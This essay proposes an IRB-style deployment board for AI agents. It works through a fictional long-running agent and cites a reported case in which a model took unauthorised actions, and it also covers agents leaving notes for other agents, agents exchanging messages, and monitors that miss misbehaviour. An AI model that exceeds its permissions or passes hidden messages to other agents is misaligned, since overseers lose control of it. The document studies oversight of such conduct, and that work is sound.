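After half a century of IRBs, nobody has established how well they protect people. *A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found no study that had tested this. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported that the two responsible federal agencies still had not assessed it, partly because no validated measures existed.

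Federal agencies inspect IRBs mainly to check that they follow the regulations. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021. Together, the two agencies oversee about 2,300 IRBs.

The GAO recommended that the agencies work with outside experts to find ways of measuring IRBs' effectiveness, and suggested auditing meetings, surveying research participants and using mock protocols, which are the same as planted files. HHS asked its advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, for advice. SACHRP (2023) explained that the abuses that led to IRBs seem to have become rarer, but researchers' training and attitudes have changed too, so it is hard to tell how much IRBs contributed without something like a randomised trial. Harm to a participant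 also doesn't prove that an IRB failed, since its job is to accept reasonable risks.

SACHRP recommended more inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness. Inspectors tend to check what is easy to count, such as whether enough members attended. In October 2024, OHRP and the FDA held a webinar where five experts discussed four possible measures: monitoring studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of IRBs' deliberations. According to Salim (2025), in *OHRP and FDA Webinar Summary and Resources*, the speakers thought the field still needed to agree on what "effectiveness" meant.

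The GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented, even though HHS adopted no new way of measuring effectiveness. Another GAO recommendation, that HHS assess each year whether it inspects enough IRBs, was still open in December 2025, when the department said staff cuts would slow its progress.

Formal credentials are a particularly weak substitute for evidence of good judgement. During the 2009 investigation that Kutz describes, the GAO also created a fake IRB whose only office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" HHS registered it, and a real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to trials involving invasive surgery. Even if a deployment board has a charter, trained members and perfect minutes, its company still needs to check whether it catches unsafe deployments.

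### Outcomes a deployment board can track

An AI company has an advantage over HHS because it can watch what happens after each approval. It controls the systems its agents use and can record what they do.

| Outcome | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses after approval | Hazards that the board rated too low | Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the count can rise while the agents become safer |
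| Breached conditions | Conditions that teams ignore or can't meet | The board may have set a good condition that the team broke |
| Refusals later judged needless | Excessive caution | A refused agent never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done |

After an incident, reviewers should check the file for what the board could have known. If the file included the danger and members rated it low, the board made a mistake. If the danger was missing from the file, the company should look first at how the team and the second analysts prepared it. Reviewers should also examine some approvals that went well, since reviewing only incidents would miss careless decisions that happened to cause no harm.

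Breached conditions may be the most useful of the three because they should happen often enough to count. The company can check its logs to see whether an agent ran longer than the board allowed or whether nobody was on duty to stop it. Logs won't show everything, and in 2026 outside testers found gaps in one company's oversight of its internal agents.

Needless refusals are the hardest mistakes to identify. When a team reapplies with better tests and the board approves the same agent, the first refusal may still have been right, because the board had weaker evidence at the time. To look for needless refusals, the company could run some refused agents in an isolated environment, or ask outside assessors to reread a sample of refused applications without knowing the board's decisions. Both methods can give wrong answers. But if the company tracks only incidents, the board will learn only from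 its mistaken approvals and will probably grow more cautious each year.

Disasters are too rare to show how good a board is. Suppose a board approves 35 deployments a year. A good board that allows one disaster in every 1,000 approvals has a 70% chance of going ten years without one, and a bad board that allows one in every 500 has a 50% chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help the directors tell which board they had. The same problem weakened the evidence that a new voting method had made FDA committees' advice safer, because few of the drugs they recommended later left the market.

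Near misses are more frequent, but people can choose not to report them. If the company rewards the board for low numbers, members and teams will have a reason to define a near miss narrowly.

### The cost of review

IFP's field research found studies that IRBs had delayed by more than a year. The longest delay, 2.5 years, was for a rare-disease study that used only samples already in storage. The university required the investigators to work through an employee who wrote IRB applications. The first draft took six months, and a series of contradictory edits followed. When IFP described the study to an independent IRB, the IRB said the study would almost certainly have been exempt from full review, and that the exemption would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days.

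Delays can also lead to deaths. IFP cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. Any such estimate depends on how much earlier the results would have arrived and how quickly doctors would have acted on them. IFP accepts that nobody can calculate the harm precisely.

IFP is an advocate, and its worst cases can't establish how common long delays are. Its comparison of review times covers only one veterans' hospital, between 2009 and 2011, and one independent IRB. Nobody has measured whether the faster boards protect people equally well. The evidence still shows that review can impose large burdens without anyone having identified a serious ethical problem.

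IFP attributes the delays to how HHS enforced IRB rules. From 1998 to 2002, HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight leading research institutions for breaking the rules, and its inspectors often focused on missing paperwork. Universities responded by hiring compliance staff, whose main task was to avoid another suspension. SACHRP warns that organisations neglect whatever their performance measures leave out. A company's deployment board will tend to refuse too much if directors look only at incidents, and to approve too much if they look only at speed.

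A company should record how long each file waits, and separate the team's time from the board's. The board causes the whole delay when a complete file waits six weeks for a meeting, but its verdict causes little of the delay when an agent waits six weeks because nobody has run an eight-hour test. The company should examine the slowest cases as closely as the average, which would have hidden the 2.5-year study. It should also let applicants comment on the board anonymously, because most of the researchers IFP spoke to feared retaliation and would criticise their IRBs only anonymously.

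The tests also take time. A board with 40 files a year would have 45% more reading if it added eight second readings, four disguised repeats and six planted files. Having members judge some test files alone would save time, but it would test only their individual judgments and not their discussion. The directors should see the test results next to the waiting times. If the median wait falls from ten days to four while the board starts missing flaws that it used to catch, the directors should give it more time or more staff.

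## One deployment taken through a board, from filing to re-review

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended its own staff's access to a model because of the model's behavior, and had later restored access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the repairs in detail, but OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about who decided what. This section follows an invented case through a board, from filing to re-review, to show what those decisions might have looked like.

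### The pause OpenAI reported in July 2026

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff were using it on a limited, monitored basis when it began taking unauthorised actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs, added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

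OpenAI then replayed a small set of the episodes that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had gone several weeks without seeing a serious circumvention. The pause therefore probably began in June or earlier.

In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said of the pause that a popular system had been "taken down for further testing at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI did not disclose who ordered the pause, how long it lasted, or whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed either the first deployment or the restart. It also gave no number for the replays and did not say what result would have kept the model off. If the team that wanted the model back also rated the missed actions as minor, the rating is much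 less reliable. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay, so a clean replay may mean only that it behaved differently that time.

OpenAI's directors have sometimes delayed releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. In September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Those cases concerned releases, and outsiders still don't know what part the committee plays in internal use.

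Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but objected to the restart, arguing that OpenAI had become better at catching the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. That criticism may be too strong, since OpenAI did train the model to behave better. A board considering a restart would still need separate figures for how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it.

### Day 0: the file arrives

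Heron is an invented long-running agent, and all its numbers are invented too. On day 0, the team that built it asks the board to let 40 colleagues give it tasks lasting up to 72 hours, and to let Heron change the company's main research code. The board has already approved an older version for eight-hour runs. The team has tested the new version on 300 tasks, none longer than eight hours, and reports that Heron followed its instructions in 97% of them.

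The team labels the file "further training of an approved model", a category that would normally go to a single reviewer. An assistant to the board's chair reads the file and sees that the team wants runs nine times as long as its longest test, so the assistant sends it to the full board despite the label.

If the company had let the applicant classify the case, the single reviewer would have checked whether Heron's test results matched the older version's. They would have matched, because both sets of tests stopped at eight hours. Forty people could have been using Heron by the evening, and it would have run for 72 hours for the first time on a user's real project.

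### Days 1 and 2: the second analysis and the first vote

On day 1, two analysts who had no part in building Heron review the raw test records. The 97% figure is correct, but the failures are concentrated in the long tasks. Heron ignored an instruction in nine tasks, and six of those were among the 24 that ran for more than six hours. Its failure rate was 25% in these long tasks and about 1% in the rest. The analysts also find that the monitor checks one action at a time, and that nobody has tested whether it would detect a problem that builds up over many steps. An engineer has objected in the file that a 72-hour run starting on a Friday will continue through a weekend when nobody is on duty.

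By noon on day 2, all seven members have sent the secretary their sealed judgements. One member, an employee, discloses being in talks about joining Heron's team. That member answers questions at the meeting but does not vote, and the secretary leaves their judgement out of the count.

The other six are two employees and four outsiders. This board always has six votes. If nobody has to step aside, an employee chosen by lot sits out, so a recusal never changes how hard it is to get an approval. The board sends a file back for more evidence if there are two or three objections, and refuses it if there are four. These thresholds are the best ones for six votes, given the error rates from the earlier five-member example.

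In their sealed judgements, the six are evenly split on whether to approve. During the discussion, one of the doubters realises they had misread the file as giving Heron internet access. The chair then reads out the question: "Does the file show that Heron is acceptably safe for unsupervised runs of 72 hours, with permission to change the main research code?" All six vote at the same time. Four say yes and two say no, so the file goes back.

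If the six had voted aloud in order of seniority, with the two objectors last, each objector would have heard at least four colleagues say yes. If either had given way, the count would have been 5–1, and a single objection doesn't send a file back. Newham and Midjord estimated that about 9% of sequential votes at the FDA were herd votes. If each objector had a 9% chance of giving way, at least one would do so about one time in six. The true chance would probably be higher, because the 9% average includes the first voters, who had nobody to follow.

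### Days 3 to 9: conditions and a second vote

Each objector has to say what would change their mind. One wants tests that last as long as the runs the team is asking for. The other wants proof that the monitor can follow a whole run, and a person on duty whenever Heron is working. The chair gives the team until day 9.

The team decides that 24 hours would cover most of what its colleagues need, and narrows its request to that. It runs 40 tasks of 24 hours each in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with a new monitor that reads the whole run. Heron ignores an instruction in two of the 40. Two failures are too few to test a monitor, so the analysts stage another 30 runs with planted misbehaviour. The monitor pauses 27 of them. The analysts, who have no stake in the result, rate two of the three misses as minor and the third as moderate.

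The board can now combine the two figures. If Heron misbehaves in 5% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of those, one task in 200 will contain a failure that nobody stops. Ten users could easily run 200 tasks in three months. The board therefore needs conditions that make one undetected failure tolerable, and it writes them into the question:

- Ten named people may use Heron, for runs of up to 24 hours.
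- Heron works on an isolated copy of the research code, and a person reads each change before anyone uses it.
- A duty officer from the security team is available whenever Heron is running. Only that officer can restart a run that the monitor has paused.
- The approval lapses after 90 days.

The third condition is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement. When OpenAI's new monitor pauses a run, the user reviews the alert and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. This review is quick, but the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

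On day 9 the board approves the deployment by five votes to one. The dissenter points out that the analysts modelled their planted misbehaviour on failures they had already seen, whereas OpenAI's trouble came from failures nobody had thought to test for. The chief executive receives the dissent unedited and may still stop the deployment, but decides not to. The chief executive had written in a sealed note on day 1 that they would approve the original request, so the board has changed the outcome.

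### Day 12: a request to override the limit

The head of research still wants 72-hour runs. Under the company's rules, no executive can lift a condition the board has set, so the request goes to a committee of directors. The secretary opens an override record.

| Entry | Record for day 12 |
|---|---|
| Who | The head of research, whose bonus depends partly on a target that Heron would help to meet |
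| What | Runs of 72 hours; the board approved 24 hours by 5–1 |
| Why | Disputes the facts, claiming that Heron fails no more often in long runs |
| Evidence | Six 72-hour test runs without a failure, finished on day 11; **the board has not seen them** |
| Who was told | All board members and directors, the same day |
| Outcome | The directors send the six runs to the board, and the 24-hour limit stays |

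The new evidence is weak. If Heron failed in a quarter of its 72-hour runs, it would still get through six in a row without a failure about 18% of the time. The board asks for 40 such runs, and the team doesn't apply again.

The company keeps the record of the failed request because a count of successful overrides would not show how often executives had pushed for one. The directors also need someone who can interpret test results for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the company.

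### Events that reopen the file

Like researchers under an IRB, Heron's team needs approval before it makes changes. The board lists the events that trigger a re-review so that it doesn't have to meet about every adjustment.

| Event | What happens to Heron in the meantime | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The team wants more users, longer runs or new permissions | Work continues within the old limits | Full board |
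| The team retrains Heron or makes the monitor less sensitive | The old version stays in use | One reviewer if repeat tests match, otherwise the full board |
| The monitor fails for more than an hour | All runs stop | Duty officer, who reports to the board |
| Heron does something that the file did not anticipate | All runs stop | Full board |

The entry on the monitor's sensitivity comes from OpenAI's experience. OpenAI made its first safeguards after the pause deliberately strict and has kept tuning them to interrupt users less. It says this hasn't weakened them, which may be true, but members who approved a deployment because of a particular monitor should know when the team changes it.

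OpenAI already accepts a similar duty for the safety reports on its most capable models. Under European rules, it reviews them at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to other systems raises the risk.

### Day 41: who may stop the agent

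On day 41, one of the ten users notices that Heron has been leaving notes in a shared folder that other teams' agents can read. The notes look harmless and nothing has gone wrong, but the user reports it, and the duty officer stops every run within minutes.

At OpenAI, people who saw early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in did not respond this way. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but nobody understood the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". A rule that requires people to report only serious problems depends on the first person who sees one recognising that it is serious.

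The Common Rule offers a better model. It requires institutions to have written procedures for promptly telling the IRB about unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", so harm to bystanders counts. Under HHS guidance, a problem qualifies if it is unexpected, possibly related to the research, and a sign of greater risk than people had recognised. Here, the problem was unexpected because the file never mentioned the shared folder, related to the deployment because Heron wrote the notes, and a sign of greater risk because agents that influence one another are riskier than agents that don't. The user only had to notice that the problem was unexpected. The duty officer could judge the other two criteria after stopping the runs.

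The power to stop an agent should be spread widely. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, proposes giving each of several groups a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency until people have had time to consider it properly. OpenAI's August rule on serious alerts gives part of this power to its safety, security and research teams. The company's 2025 framework also has a fast track for urgent risks, in which the advisory group reviews the risk while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response, but the chair has no authority to stop anything alone.

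For Heron, a user can stop their own run, and the duty officer or any board member can stop all runs. Nobody needs to prove the danger is real first, because a mistaken stop wastes only a few hours of work. But after an unexpected problem, only the board can allow a restart. When an IRB suspends a study, it must give its reasons and report promptly to the researcher, the institution's officials and the federal agency concerned.

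The board meets on day 43. It lets Heron resume without access to the shared folder and asks the security team to find out whether any other agent had acted on the notes. OpenAI also restarted work in stages after the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed its paused workloads one at a time, and still held back some smaller experiments when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

### Day 60: an emergency approval

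On day 60, attackers get into the company's payroll system. The head of security believes Heron could find the flaw they are using, but the board has approved Heron only for research code. The head of security allows a single use for 24 hours and tells the board's chair at once. Heron finds the flaw on the first night.

The board reviews the decision four working days later, within the five-day limit borrowed from the FDA's rule on emergency treatment. It can't undo the use, and the good outcome could lead members to approve the decision without scrutiny, so the chair asks them to judge it only by what the head of security knew at the time. The members agree that an attack was under way, that waiting for a vote would have made the damage worse, and that the use stayed within the 24 hours and the one system. But they also find that nobody had arranged for the permissions to expire automatically,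 so Heron could have kept its access to payroll data.

The approval doesn't set a precedent, and any later use needs review in advance, as under the FDA's rule. If the security team expects to need Heron during another attack, it should file an ordinary request now, while there is time to test Heron.

### Day 92: renewal or expiry

Under HHS guidance, an IRB's approval of a study expires if the IRB hasn't renewed it by the date set for the next review, and the research must stop unless stopping would harm people already taking part. Similarly, if Heron's approval hasn't been renewed, the company's systems will withdraw Heron's permissions on day 99, whether the team or the board caused the delay. The team has already written down how to end a run safely, since cutting off an agent in the middle of a change could also do damage.

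IRBs must review riskier studies at least once a year, but yearly review would be too infrequent for an agent whose makers may retrain it every month. Ninety days is a guess at a reasonable interval, and the board could lengthen it for an agent with a good record.

The team applies for renewal on day 92 and asks to double the number of users. The ten existing users have run 212 tasks. Heron ignored an instruction in 17 of them, or 8%, compared with 5% in the tests. The monitor caught 14 of the 17, or 82%, compared with 90%. People checking the code found the other three before anyone used the changes. With so few cases, both differences could be due to chance, but both results are worse than in the tests. The logs also include two weekend runs that began when no duty officer was available.

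The board decides the renewal by asking whether it would approve Heron today on this evidence. On day 95 it votes 6–0 to renew the approval for another 90 days under the same limits. It refuses to add users, and it requires the duty officer rule to be enforced automatically, so a run can't start unless an officer has signed in.

### A model charter

A written procedure can make weak approvals look sound. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgement and companies under pressure will carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Westover is criticising a system of outside auditors, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a company's own board.

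A charter can let the board approve something narrower than "this model is safe", though it can't supply the missing science. Heron's approval depended mainly on an isolated copy of the code and people who read every change. Those protections would have worked even if the members had misjudged the model. If no such limits can make a use tolerable, the board should be willing to refuse every version of the file.

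In the charter below, "direct evidence" means a study of real panels, or a documented incident at an AI company, that concerns the practice itself. "Analogy" means a similar rule or record from an older panel. "Judgement" means reasoning about incentives, or arithmetic with invented numbers.

| Clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The board reviews first internal use, new permissions, longer unsupervised runs, and tests with reduced safeguards. | Direct evidence: the July pause and the Hugging Face break-in |
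| 2. The chair's staff, never the applicant, decide how much review a change needs. | Analogy: HHS advice on exempt research |
| 3. Every file includes a second analysis by people who did not build the model. If a required item is missing, the deployment stays off. | Analogy: the FDA staff's briefing papers |
| 4. Directors appoint three employees and four outsiders, each for one three-year term. Nobody who gains from an approval may vote on it. | Analogy for conflicts: FDA members' ties and votes. Judgement for the numbers |
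| 5. Members write sealed judgements before they meet. | Judgement |
| 6. Six members vote at the same moment on a written question that includes any conditions. | Direct evidence: FDA votes before and after 2007 |
| 7. Two or three objections send the file back, and four refuse it. An abstention counts as an objection. | Judgement for the thresholds. Analogy for abstentions: IRB voting |
| 8. Executives may stop what the board has approved, but may not approve what it has refused or loosen its conditions. | Analogy: the Common Rule |
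| 9. Directors with no management job hear appeals, and send new evidence to the board first. | Judgement |
| 10. Approval lapses after 90 days, or sooner if a listed event occurs. | Analogy for expiry: IRBs' continuing review. Judgement for the 90 days |
| 11. Staff report unexpected behaviour the same day, even if it looks harmless. | Direct evidence: the early signs that OpenAI's staff did not act on |
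| 12. The duty officer or any board member can stop all use at once. After an unexpected problem, only the board can restore it. | Analogy: IRBs' power to suspend. Judgement on who else should have it |
| 13. The head of security may allow one emergency use for up to 24 hours. The board reviews it within five working days. | Analogy: the FDA's emergency rule. Judgement for the 24 hours |
| 14. Outside assessors plant flawed files every year, and directors see the results next to the board's waiting times. | Analogy: the GAO's invented device |
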